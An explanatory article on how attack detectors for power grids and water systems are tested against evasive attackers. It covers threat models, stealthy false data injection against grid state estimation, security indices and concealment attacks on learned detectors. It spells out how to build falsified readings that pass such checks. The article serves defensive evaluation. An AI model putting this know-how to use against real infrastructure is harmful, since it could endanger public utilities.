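# Adversarial robustness testing of AI attack detectors in power grids and other critical infrastructure

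## What attack detectors do and how a robustness test is set up

Power grids, water works and factories run on industrial control systems (ICS), which are the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that operate a physical process. An attack detector is a program that examines the sensor readings or network messages of such a system and raises an alarm when it finds signs of tampering. Research now focuses on detectors that learn from data what to treat as suspicious. Adversarial robustness testing measures how such a detector performs against an attacker who expects it and designs the attack to evade it. The result can differ sharply from ordinary accuracy, because a detector that catches an attack in a recorded data set may miss the same attack once the attacker also falsifies a few readings.

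Detectors attract interest partly because preventive security is hard to add to old equipment. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a "systematization of knowledge" covering 609 publications, notes that industrial devices stay in service for up to 30 years and often lack the computing power for cryptography. Detectors are popular because they monitor passively and are easy to add to existing installations, according to *IPAL* (2021), a paper on making detectors portable between industrial protocols. Lamberts and colleagues counted 130 new detection approaches in 2021.

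### From the sensor to the control room

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the level in a tank or the voltage on a line, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and commands an actuator such as a valve or a circuit breaker. In a plant, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. At a remote site, it may be a remote terminal unit. One pass round the loop takes from milliseconds to minutes.

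On a power grid or water network, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system oversees these loops. A control server polls the field devices at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), displays the values on the operators' screens and logs them in a database called the historian. Power stations generally use a distributed control system, which is suited to a single site. It exchanges data with the grid's SCADA system so that the station's output matches demand.

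A detector of process values usually takes its input near the top of this chain. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studies an arrangement in which the PLCs report readings to the SCADA system, which feeds them to the detector. Because the detector works on these reported values, anyone who controls the link between a PLC and the SCADA system controls part of its input. Stuxnet, the malware that changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges, also falsified the reported readings.

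A false value inserted between the sensor and the controller misleads the controller as well. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), using a room-sized experimental water-treatment plant. They sent the PLC a falsely high pH reading, and it kept the acid pump running until the water became dangerously acidic.

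### Process values, network traffic and labelled attacks

Detectors that watch process values rely on the physical laws that govern a plant. If an intake valve opens, the water level should rise; if the reported level stays flat, something is wrong with the valve, the sensor or the controller. In the usual procedure, which Urbina and colleagues describe, a model derived from equations or fitted to past data predicts each reading, and a statistical test examines the residual r, the difference between prediction and observation. A stateless test raises an alarm whenever the size of r exceeds a threshold. A stateful test accumulates deviations over time. One common version, the cumulative sum, starts at S = 0 and at each step replaces S with max(0, S + |r| − δ), where the constant δ is large enough to stop S from growing in normal operation.

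At the treatment plant, the researchers kept a pump running while its status messages read "off". The stateless test missed the attack and the stateful test detected it, with both set to a false-alarm probability of 1%.

The quantity a detector scores also limits what it can detect. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) altered recordings from a sodium test loop with 143 data channels and ran eleven detectors on them. One detector scored how quickly readings changed. Readings from a sensor frozen at a false value change less than those from a healthy, slightly noisy one, so this detector rated frozen sensors as less suspicious than normal ones and did worse than chance. A detector that compared levels separated frozen sensors from normal ones perfectly.

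Network detectors examine messages instead. In one example from Lamberts and colleagues, a classifier labels each Modbus TCP packet benign or malicious based on its source, destination, length and commanded set point. Modbus TCP is an industrial protocol that has no authentication by default. *Using Temporal and Topological Features for Intrusion Detection in Operational Networks* (2019) explains that process and network monitoring each miss attacks that the other can detect. An intruder who already controls the control equipment and doesn't need to move between machines leaves little trace in the traffic but disturbs the process. Process monitoring misses data theft because it doesn't affect the process.

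Detectors also differ in their training data. The packet classifier learned from labelled examples of normal and malicious traffic. Collecting such examples requires a system under attack, which is difficult to arrange where safety is at stake. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) also stresses that a detector that matches known patterns offers no protection against a new kind of attack. An anomaly detector learns only normal behaviour and raises an alarm when new data depart from it by more than a threshold. Lamberts and colleagues give the example of a program that finds rules that always hold in normal data, such as "if the inlet valve is open, the tank is below its maximum", and flags every violation.

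Anomaly detectors don't need attack samples for training, but they also tend to flag harmless behavior they haven't seen before. Blakely trained on the plant's full history because a detector fitted only to the most common operating state would treat rarer states as attacks.

### A reconstruction-based detector, step by step

Many anomaly detectors rely on reconstruction error, the difference between a reading and the model's reproduction of it. The detector that Erba and colleagues tested uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. The network trains only on normal data. At each time step, it receives the current readings of all n sensors together with those of preceding steps, and it adjusts its parameters to minimize the mean squared error between the actual and reproduced readings. After training, it reproduces readings accurately if they fit the normal pattern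 and poorly if they don't.

In operation, the detector takes the difference dᵢ between the reported and the reproduced value of each sensor, squares the differences and averages them:

ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

Suppose three sensors, each scaled from 0 to 1, report a tank level of 0.50, an inflow of 0.60 and a pump pressure of 0.40, and the network returns 0.80, 0.60 and 0.42. The differences of −0.30, 0 and −0.02 give an ε of about 0.030. The detector averages ε over a window of recent steps and compares that average with a threshold, here 0.020. With a window of three steps and earlier errors of 0.001 and 0.002, the average is 0.011 and the alarm stays off. If the next step also has an error of 0.030, the average rises to 0.021 and the alarm goes off. Averaging over a window suppresses brief false alarms, but it also delays true ones.

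The detector's designers set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data, so about one in 200 normal training steps exceeds it before the window smooths the errors. Erba and colleagues used a 45-minute window on a simulated water network with readings every 15 minutes, and a 60-second window on a physical testbed with readings every second.

Because ε is an average, an attacker can avoid triggering the alarm by keeping it below the threshold, even if the false readings don't match the normal pattern at every sensor. Averaging also reduces the effect of a discrepancy at a single sensor. If one of 82 sensors differs by 0.30 and the rest match, ε is only 0.001.

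### Recall, precision and false-positive rate

Testers compare the alarms with the known attack times and count four outcomes. The counts below are invented, but they reproduce the rates that Erba and colleagues reported for the autoencoder on the simulated network before any concealment.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack samples | 780 | 520 | 1,300 |
| Normal samples | 87 | 8,613 | 8,700 |

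Recall is the share of attack samples that the detector flags (780 of 1,300, or 60%). Precision is the share of flagged samples that are attacks (780 of 867, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that the detector flags (87 of 8,700, or 1%). Accuracy is a poor guide because a detector that never raised an alarm would still classify 87% of these samples correctly. Precision also depends on how common attacks are in the test data, and attacks are rare on a working grid.

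All these rates are per sample, and Blakely notes that the fraction of disturbed instants flagged can differ from the fraction of attacks detected. A recall of 60% could mean that the detector caught every attack after a delay, or that it missed some attacks. Blakely also converts the false-positive rate into false alarms per day. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day and a rate of 1% about 29.

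### The threat model

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states the assumptions about the attacker. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 (2025), classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For an industrial detector, the threat model covers what the attacker knows, can read, can change and wants.

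Robustness tests differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. This knowledge may include the training data, the features (the signals that the detector uses), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and justifies white-box tests as a check against the worst case. In many fields, a black-box attacker may still query the model and learn from its outputs. Erba and colleagues rule this out for a control system because a failed query could set off the alarm. Their black-box attacker knows that the detector uses deep learning and has eavesdropped on normal readings. Their white-box attacker also knows the model's internals and exact thresholds.

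A robustness test specifies which signals the attacker can read and which the attacker can change, since these may differ. Someone who has compromised the SCADA system can read and alter everything. An attacker who wiretaps the incoming traffic may see every sensor but be able to falsify only those of one substation. An intruder confined to that substation can neither read nor alter anything outside it. Erba and colleagues test all three situations and express the limit on changes as at most k of the n readings.

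NIST groups attacks on AI models by the attacker's goal. Integrity violations make a model give wrong answers, availability breakdowns make it unusable, and privacy compromises leak information about the model or its data. The attacks in this field are mostly integrity violations. An evasion attack changes the data that a trained detector receives so that the detector classifies an attack as normal. A concealment attack is an evasion attack that falsifies reported sensor values to hide a disturbance already under way, and testers usually score it by how much the detector's recall falls. Urbina and colleagues prefer to measure the physical damage that an attacker can do while staying undetected, and relate it to the number of false alarms that the operator accepts. Their measure is closer to the operator's main concern, but it requires a plant, or a model of one, in which damage can develop.

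Poisoning corrupts the data a detector is trained on. Industrial detectors are exposed to it because operators often retrain them on fresh data as the plant's normal signals drift. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared eleven detectors trained on contaminated data from a water-treatment testbed.

The threat model must also cover the defence. Adversarial training, one of the better-tested defences against evasion, generates manipulated examples during training and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. It usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Erba and colleagues argue that it does not apply to reconstruction-based detectors, because these train on normal data and have no attack class for the examples. Other defences may look strong only because they were tested against weak attackers. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13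 published defences with attacks designed for each. NIST cites this work and recommends testing any new defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Why perturbation bounds from image tests fit sensor data poorly

Much of the method for testing evasion comes from image recognition. In those tests, the attacker may alter every pixel, but the tester limits the size of the change, either in total or per pixel, so that a person still recognises the picture even when the model misclassifies it. Citing two studies of network-security models, NIST reports that attacks designed for continuous data such as images produce infeasible examples when the data must obey constraints.

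Sensor data break several assumptions that hold for images, the first being that all values share a scale. On a simulated chemical plant, Blakely found that the limits on how fast a signal may change ranged from 0.053 to 275.67 per second, in units as different as kilopascals and percentages. Applying the same numerical bound to every signal would prevent some from changing and leave others practically unconstrained.

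Readings also depend on one another. For example, if a pump is off, its speed must read zero. A tiny change to one value may therefore contradict another, while a large change across several related sensors may look normal. Erba and colleagues call a reading that is abnormal only given the others a contextual anomaly. Even genuine old readings can create a contextual anomaly if the attacker replays them on some sensors while the rest report live values.

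An intruder in one substation can change only a few readings, though possibly by a lot, whereas an attacker targeting an image classifier makes small changes across the whole image. The natural bound on the intruder is therefore the number of altered readings. The intruder must also compute each false value before the next sample is due, because the physical process keeps changing.

Blakely replaces the global bound with a separate envelope for each channel, made up of the range the signal has occupied and a ceiling above it. Four tiers of attacker are defined by how they use this envelope. The first keeps false values within the range of normal operation, the second spreads them across the whole permitted range, and the third pushes them towards its limits. The fourth, included for comparison, may exceed those limits. The scheme allows attacks to be compared between plants that share no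 equipment. However, Blakely acknowledges that the physical process might not be able to produce the resulting values. The disturbances are also not optimised against any detector, so a detector that scores well could still do badly against an attacker who does optimise.

### Test systems, from recordings to running plants

Several test systems recur in the literature. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) and WADI (Water Distribution) are testbeds, laboratory installations that reproduce an industrial process for experiments, and both move real water. WADI, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, has two elevated reservoirs, six consumer tanks and 103 networked sensors connected to three PLCs. Erba and colleagues used WADI recordings of 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. BATADAL is a simulated water-distribution network from a detection competition held in 2016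 and 2017. Its dataset has 43 variables and covers a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. For electricity, researchers use the IEEE test grids, published models of transmission networks that exist only as data for calculation. The grids are named for their number of buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet, and the 14-bus and 118-bus grids are common choices.

Recorded data are the cheapest and least realistic basis for a test. A tester can alter a recording and rerun the detector at will, but the recording can't show how the plant would have responded to a false value. Emulation adds that response by using software to imitate the controllers and their network and connecting them to a simulated process. Urbina and colleagues group setups that include some real hardware with pure simulation because an algorithm still computes the physics.

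A physical testbed has real pumps, noise and delays, but its builders usually choose and carry out the attacks. A cyber range is a larger exercise environment where people attack and defend at the same time, so their decisions affect the result. Infrastructure in live operation offers the most realistic conditions but the least freedom to experiment, because a test must not endanger the supply.

The data and the attack in one study can be at different levels of this scale. Blakely used telemetry from a real facility but applied the attacks to copies of the recordings. One remedy is to combine levels, but Urbina and colleagues found no earlier work in their review that had validated a detector on simulations, a testbed and real-world data together. They used all three, taking the real-world data from the network traffic of a working SCADA system that managed more than 100 PLCs.

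## False measurements that a grid's consistency check cannot see

Grid meters are noisy and sometimes fail, so operators infer the network's voltages and flows from many measurements, a calculation called state estimation. It includes a bad-data check, designed to catch faulty meters, that tests whether the readings agree with one another under the physics of the network. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved that an attacker who knows the network model can choose false readings that leave the result of this check unchanged. They called this false data injection. The check involves no machine learning, and the proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

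### The estimate and its residual test

The quantities that operators want to know are the state variables, written x. In the simplest model these are voltage angles, which express how far the alternating voltage at each bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. Power flows along a line roughly in proportion to the difference between the angles at its two ends. Meters measure these flows and also the injections, meaning the net power that enters the grid at each bus. With n state variables and m meters, the readings z follow

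z = Hx + e

where e is the measurement error and H is a matrix with one row per meter and one column per state variable. The entries of H depend on which lines connect which buses and on the lines' electrical properties. Engineers call this the DC power flow model, although the grid carries alternating current. It is a linear approximation to the true equations.

Because there are more meters than state variables, no single x fits all the noisy readings. The estimator finds the best compromise by weighted least squares:

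x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W weights each meter by the inverse of its error variance, so precise meters count for more. The estimate implies a set of readings, Hx̂, and the residual is the difference z − Hx̂. The check raises an alarm if the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, the squared length (scaled by the error variances) follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so the operator can set τ for a chosen probability of false alarm. The grid's check compares a reading with what the other meters imply at the same moment, whereas the water-plant tests that Urbina and colleagues ran compare it with a prediction from the recent past.

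### A three-meter example

In this example, three identical lines join three buses in a triangle, and bus 3 is the reference. Meter 1 measures the flow from bus 1 to bus 3, meter 2 the flow from bus 2 to bus 3, and meter 3 the flow from bus 1 to bus 2. All three meters have equal weight. In suitable units, the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If the true angles are x = (0.10, 0.04) and the meters have no error, the readings are z = (0.10, 0.04, 0.06).

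| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimated angles | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.100, 0.040 | 0 |
| Meter 1 falsified alone | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.113, 0.047 | 0.0115 |
| Meters 1 and 3 falsified together | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.120, 0.040 | 0 |

If an attacker adds 0.02 to meter 1 alone, the measured flow between buses 1 and 2 no longer matches the difference between the other two flows. Least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly over the meters, leaving a residual of about 0.0067 on each. The residual vector has length 0.0115, so a threshold of 0.010 would catch the attack. If the attacker also adds 0.02 to meter 3, the readings exactly match those of a healthy grid whose first angle is 0.12, and the operator cannot distinguish the two cases using these meters.

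The general rule is that the attacker picks any error c to plant in the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. Here c = (0.02, 0), so a = (0.02, 0, 0.02). The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The terms in c cancel, so the residual does not change, whatever the meter noise was. The false readings therefore pass the test if the true ones would have, and the algebra does not limit the size of c.

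A less well-placed attacker can still exploit the tolerance that the operator leaves for noise. In the example, with a threshold of 0.010 and perfect meters, a change of up to 0.017 at meter 1 alone raises no alarm. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) analysed such attacks in a journal version under the same title and proved that the error they can introduce has an upper limit proportional to the unused tolerance.

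### How many meters an attack needs

Liu and colleagues simulated false data injection on five IEEE test grids with 9 to 300 buses, using the linear model. They assumed that meters measured the power injection at every bus and the power flow on every line, for a total of 490 meters on the 118-bus grid and 1,122 on the 300-bus grid.

In one set of experiments, the attacker controlled a random selection of meters. A hidden attack is mathematically guaranteed to exist once the attacker controls more meters than the total number of meters minus the number of state variables, or about 820 on the 300-bus grid, but far fewer were usually enough. With 30% of the meters, a hidden attack existed in about 60% of the trials on the 300-bus grid and about 10% on the 118-bus grid. A hidden attack was almost certain to exist at 40% of the meters on the larger grid and 60% on the smaller one.

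Selecting meters at random makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker would look for the weakest point. When the attacker could choose the meters, four were enough on all five grids. So few are enough because H is mostly zeros. Each bus connects to only a few others, so its angle affects only a few readings. To fake the angle at a bus with only one line, the attacker just has to change the injection readings at that bus and its neighbour, and the flow readings at the two ends of the line.

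With four meters, the attacker could plant some error, but not necessarily a useful one. To change one chosen state variable without changing any others, the attacker needed about ten meters in the median case, and always fewer than 40 on the 300-bus grid. Changing ten chosen variables at once took up to 140 meters. In the linear model, a large error needs no more meters than a small one. The 2009 experiments planted false values a hundred times the true estimates, and the 2011 experiments planted errors of twice the true estimates. On a working grid, anyone watching the screen would presumably find a hundredfold error absurd.

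### Objections to the linear model, and a test on control-centre software

The attacker needs to know H, which changes as operators take lines out of service for daily maintenance and equipment fails without warning. Normally only the control centre holds the current configuration. The attacker must also falsify readings from meters that are often inside protected substations. Liu and colleagues acknowledged these obstacles but argued that an intruder might break into the control centre or deceive its staff, and that it would be dangerous to assume otherwise.

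Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) answered part of this objection in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*. A hidden attack on few meters involves only one area of the grid. They proved, for the linearised relation between angles and flows, that the same false data remain hidden after changes elsewhere, as long as those changes don't alter the attacked flow measurements or which readings depend on which variables. An attacker whose model of distant lines is out of date can therefore stay hidden, although an outage next to the attacked bus could expose the attack.

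They also addressed the objection that real estimators are nonlinear. A control centre's software typically solves z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function, by repeated linear approximation. False data computed from one such approximation no longer cancel exactly, so a large enough injection might leave a visible residual. It might also keep the calculation from converging, which would itself alert the operator.

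Teixeira and colleagues tested attacks computed from a linear model on state-of-the-art control-centre software, running an example network of 14 substations, 27 buses and 40 branches. They counted an attack as successful only if the estimator converged, the bad-data test did not flag it, and the estimate of the targeted quantity was close to the attacker's intended false value. In the cases they studied, the attacks passed undetected even when the injected errors were very large, which they described as somewhat surprising. The experiment shows that nonlinearity alone is not enough to defeat the attack. But it used only one small network, so it is weaker evidence of how far an attacker could go on a large grid, where Liu and colleagues expected the linear model to be less accurate.

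Neither the 2009 paper nor the 2011 version measured physical harm, so the false estimate's effect on the power supply remained an open question. The 2009 paper warned of catastrophic effects. The 2011 version was more cautious, saying that the damage depends on how the control centre uses the estimate and that experienced operators might notice something was wrong.

### The security index

If hidden attacks are always possible for someone with enough meters, a grid's operator needs to know how many are enough, and where. Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson proposed a measure in 2010. The security index of meter k is the smallest number of meters, including k itself, that an attacker must falsify to change reading k without changing the residual. In symbols,

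αₖ = the minimum, over all c with (Hc)ₖ = 1, of the number of nonzero entries in Hc

In the triangle above, every meter has an index of 2. An index of 1 means that no other reading can contradict the meter.

*Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with five meters whose indices are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2. The fourth meter is the only one that depends on a particular state variable, so an attacker can falsify it without changing any others. Conventional redundancy analysis also flags this meter, because the operator could not estimate the full state without it. The analysis does not flag the first and fifth meters. Each appears to be backed up by other readings, but an attacker can falsify the two together without changing any others.

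Finding the index requires a search over all possible attacks. Hendrickx and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. The problem can be solved efficiently if the operator meters every injection and every line flow. The smallest hidden attack then divides the buses into two groups and shifts all the angles in one group by the same amount. Flows inside each group stay the same, and only the lines between the groups and the buses at their ends show a change. Finding the best division is a minimum-cut problem, for which fast methods exist. *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem* (2012) had already dealt with the case in which the operator meters no injections.

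With full metering, computing all the indices on an ordinary computer took 0.18 seconds for the 118-bus grid and 29 seconds for a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid. Hendrickx and colleagues then removed about half the meters from the 118-bus grid. A reference method took 118 seconds and the fast method took 0.17 seconds, but the fast method overestimated some of the indices, which makes those meters look harder to attack than they are.

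Operators can use the indices to decide which meters to secure, for instance by encrypting their messages. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) defines the aim as finding the cheapest set of meters to secure so that no hidden attack can alter a chosen set of state variables. In the triangle, securing meter 1 protects the first angle but leaves the second open to an attack through meters 2 and 3. Securing meter 3 alone protects neither, because an attacker can raise both angles by the same amount. Securing meters 1 and 2 rules out every hidden attack.

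Complete protection requires at least as many secured meters as there are state variables, or about 300 on the 300-bus grid. Few operators could afford that at once. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) describes how Dán and Sandberg replaced the exhaustive search for a protected set with a greedy method that builds the set step by step, and also considered partial protection under a limited budget.

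### Harm plotted against false alarms

A security index counts the meters an attacker must corrupt to stay hidden, not the damage the attack could do. It applies to static estimators, which treat each set of readings in isolation. *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (2016) extends the index to systems that evolve over time and points out that an attacker has more ways to stay hidden from a static estimator, because the false data need not change plausibly over time. Detectors that predict the next reading add that constraint, but an attacker can still stay close to the predictions while pushing the process off course a little at each step.

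Urbina and colleagues built their measure of physical damage around a white-box attacker of this kind, who adapts whenever the operator changes the detector. The usual measures are uninformative against such an attacker. Recall, for example, is zero at every threshold, because the attacker launches only attacks that stay below it. Lowering the threshold still limits the harm, because it forces the attacker to keep the false data closer to normal behaviour, but it also causes more false alarms.

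Urbina and colleagues therefore compare detectors on a graph. The vertical axis shows the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause in a quantity that matters for safety, such as a water level. The horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms, which the tester estimates by running the detector on attack-free data and dividing the duration by the number of alarms. Varying a detector's threshold traces a curve, and at any given time between false alarms, the detector with the lower curve is better. They prefer this measure to a false-positive rate partly because a stateful test may postpone its decision until it has more readings, so a rate per decision has no fixed meaning.

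The graph shows a difference between stateless and stateful tests that an accuracy figure can miss. A stateless test with threshold τ allows a false reading to differ from the prediction by up to τ at every step of the attack. With a stateful test that uses the cumulative sum, the attacker can use up the threshold only once. After that, each deviation can be at most δ, the constant that the test subtracts.

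On the water-treatment testbed, the researchers attacked a tank that signals a high level at 0.8 metres and overflows at 1.1 metres. An attacker who kept the reported level 0.3 metres below the real one could therefore cause a spill. Over 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each, the stateless test prevented an overflow only at thresholds so low that false alarms were frequent. The stateful test prevented it at a setting with about 170 minutes between false alarms, which would still mean eight or nine a day from one tank. That figure is uncertain because eight hours of normal operation at that rate contain only about three alarms.

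Better physical models also limited the attacker more. In attacks on the acidity control of the same testbed, an attacker could bring the pH below 5, the level that damages the plant's membranes, in under three minutes without being detected when the detector used a linear model. With the most detailed nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. On traffic from the working water utility, a model of two closely correlated signals limited the attacker more than a model of one signal, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them.

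Urbina and colleagues simulated frequency control in a power grid, with an attacker who manipulates the equipment that adjusts power output. When the controller responded only to the current error, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz indefinitely. A controller that also responded to the accumulated error pushed the frequency back, and the attacker had to reduce the manipulation to zero to stay hidden. The temporary deviation could still be large, and they note that a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators. Falsified sensor readings had the same lasting effect under both designs.

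The false-alarm axis needs recordings from a working plant, and the harm axis needs simulations. The method also cannot detect an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators. Such an attacker can keep the residual at zero while driving the process anywhere, so no threshold limits the harm.

### The visibility margin for learned detectors

Liu and colleagues could prove their result because the grid's check is a known formula. A learned detector has no such formula for the physics, but a tester with access to the model can calculate how strongly the detector responds to a small change in each input. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, a preprint by Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (October 2026), uses these calculations to extend the argument to learned detectors. It defines a visibility margin, which is the least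 detector evidence that a manipulation must reveal per unit of harm.

Harm here means a change in the output of a second model, the task, which uses the same sensors to make some judgement about the plant. Suppose the attacker controls a certain subset of sensors and changes them by b. For small changes, the detector's residual moves by Jb and the task's output by u·b, where J and u contain the models' rates of response. The margin is then

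Γ = the minimum of ‖Jb‖ over all b with u·b = 1

with the residual scaled for noise. A margin of zero means that the detector is blind to first order: some small manipulation changes the task while the residual, in the linear approximation, doesn't move at all.

In the three-bus triangle, the detector is the residual test and the task is to estimate the first angle. An attacker who controls only meter 1 and adds 0.02 to its reading shifts the estimate by 0.0133 and creates a residual of 0.0115. The margin, which is the residual divided by the shift, is about 0.87. An attacker who controls meters 1 and 3 can shift the estimate without creating a residual, so the margin is zero.

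Chebolu and colleagues took their main data from a laboratory hydraulic rig, not a grid, and tested none of the learned detectors built for substations. The rig has 17 sensor channels and 2,205 recorded cycles. Four task models predict the condition of its cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The study defines harm as a prediction that a part is healthier than it is. The main detector uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of signals that vary least in normal operation. It raises an alarm when eight of these combinations depart too far from normal.

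This detector did well by ordinary standards, flagging 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel with a false-positive rate of 3.18%. But it was blind to first order on 64.7% of the pairs of task and sensor subset that the researchers audited. The two percentages describe different attacks, since the audit covered subsets of one to four channels and assumed a manipulation chosen to evade detection. The blind share depends heavily on how many combinations the detector checks. It fell to zero with all 85 combinations but was at least 98.9% with four or fewer, because most of the subsets then gave the attacker more ways to alter the data than the detector had quantities to check.

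The margin also depends on the attacker's target. With the same detector and the same two sensors, one for temperature and one for vibration, the margin was several hundred times smaller when the target was the accumulator's condition than when it was the cooler's. A single robustness score for a detector would not show this difference.

A small margin describes only small changes and doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed, so the researchers ran full-sized attacks against the complete system. Manipulations aimed at a particular task produced falsely reassuring predictions in 11.9 to 16.9% of cases, depending on the data split, compared with 5.1 to 7.3% for manipulations that only minimised the detector's response. The targeted manipulations also set off alarms more often, in a median of 49% of cases compared with 37%. They still produced false reassurance without an alarm more often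 on four of five splits, mainly when the manipulation was small.

The margin takes only about 85 microseconds per case to compute, so the researchers propose using it to decide which sensors to audit first. Ten checks in order of margin found a median of four real failures. Ten checks in random order found none, and ten ordered by how close each case already was to the alarm threshold found two. However, a simpler ranking based only on the task's sensitivity, not on the detector, also found four. The margin is more useful than this ranking mainly for diagnosis, because it identifies which changes the detector responds to weakly. It is a poor predictor of the amount of harm, with a rank correlation of only −0.075 across all states and attacks on the rig.

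Chebolu and colleagues repeated the audit with two neural-network detectors, GDN, which learns how sensors relate to one another, and TranAD, which uses the transformer architecture. They found no exact blind spot in the 128 combinations of task and sensor subset that they examined, but both detectors had combinations with very small margins, and targeted attacks exposed between 24 and 39 vulnerable combinations on each split of the data. In a separate test on the principal-component detector, attackers without full access who trained substitute models caused from about a third to all of the harm that full access allowed. In the linear approximation, their attacks caused almost no response in the real detector.

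The remedy, similar to protecting meters on a grid, is to check a sensor or data source independently. This can raise the margin but never lower it. In a second data set, on crop yields, a linear detector had six blind subsets among the 31 possible combinations of five data sources. Checking fertiliser use directly left two of these, and checking the reported acreage removed all six.

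## Concealing attacks from detectors trained on water-system data

An attacker facing a neural-network detector can search for false readings that the network reproduces well, or learn from normal data what such readings look like, even though there is no formula to cancel. In 2020, Erba and colleagues tried both approaches against the autoencoder described earlier and compared them with replaying old readings. Their study is a useful model of a benchmark robustness test because they kept the detector fixed, varied what the attacker knew and controlled, and reported the recall for each combination.

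### The objective and the three attackers

The test begins with a disturbance already under way, such as a pump that the attacker has switched off. The true readings x would set off the alarm, so the attacker adds a falsification δ to them, aiming for

(1/n) · Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))² < threshold

where x̂ᵢ is the network's reproduction of the falsified reading at sensor i. For every sensor that the attacker cannot change, δᵢ is zero.

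In the earlier three-sensor example, the true readings of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40 gave an error of about 0.030, above the threshold of 0.020. Suppose the attacker can falsify only the tank level and reports it as 0.70. With this input, the network might output 0.78, 0.60 and 0.42. The error would then fall to about 0.002, even though the other two readings are still true.

Erba and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the false values. In one, the replay attacker sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day, which requires no computation and no knowledge of the detector. To hide a 50-hour disturbance, for example, this attacker replays the readings from 72 hours earlier.

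The white-box attacker can calculate the error of any candidate reading before sending it, and searches within each sensor's normal range until the error drops below the threshold or the search reaches a preset limit.

The black-box attacker trains a separate autoencoder on normal readings intercepted from the plant. During the disturbance, the attacker feeds the true readings into this autoencoder and replaces them with its outputs, which are closer to the normal pattern.

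### Recall after concealment

The researchers ran the attacks on BATADAL, the simulated water network, and on WADI, the physical testbed. They had to recreate the BATADAL attack data because the competition's organisers had already concealed some of the attacks by hand. The table shows the detector's recall over the time steps during attacks.

| Sensors the attacker can falsify | Data set | No concealment | Replay | White-box search | Black-box autoencoder |
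|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All | WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Those of one controller | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Those of one controller | WADI | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

When the attacker controlled every sensor, replaying old readings concealed attacks at least as well as the white-box search. Replayed readings from the whole plant are genuine and consistent with one another, so the detector has few anomalies to find. The white-box search did not always succeed within its limit, and Erba and colleagues note that its solutions are not necessarily optimal. A more thorough search might lower the detector's recall further.

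The ranking changed when the attacker controlled only the sensors connected to one PLC. On WADI, replay then had almost no effect, while the white-box search still reduced recall to 0.12. The black-box attacker in these rows could read every sensor but falsify only those connected to one PLC. When the attacker could read only that PLC's sensors as well, recall was 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI, so the restriction weakened the attack but did not stop it.

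Which sensors the attacker could alter mattered more than how many. In another experiment, the attacker was limited to the sensors whose readings the unrestricted attacks had changed most often. The white-box search lowered recall on WADI to 0.25 with two of the 82 sensors and to 0.12 with four. BATADAL was harder to attack, with recall falling only to 0.52 with two of its 43 sensors and to 0.35 with four.

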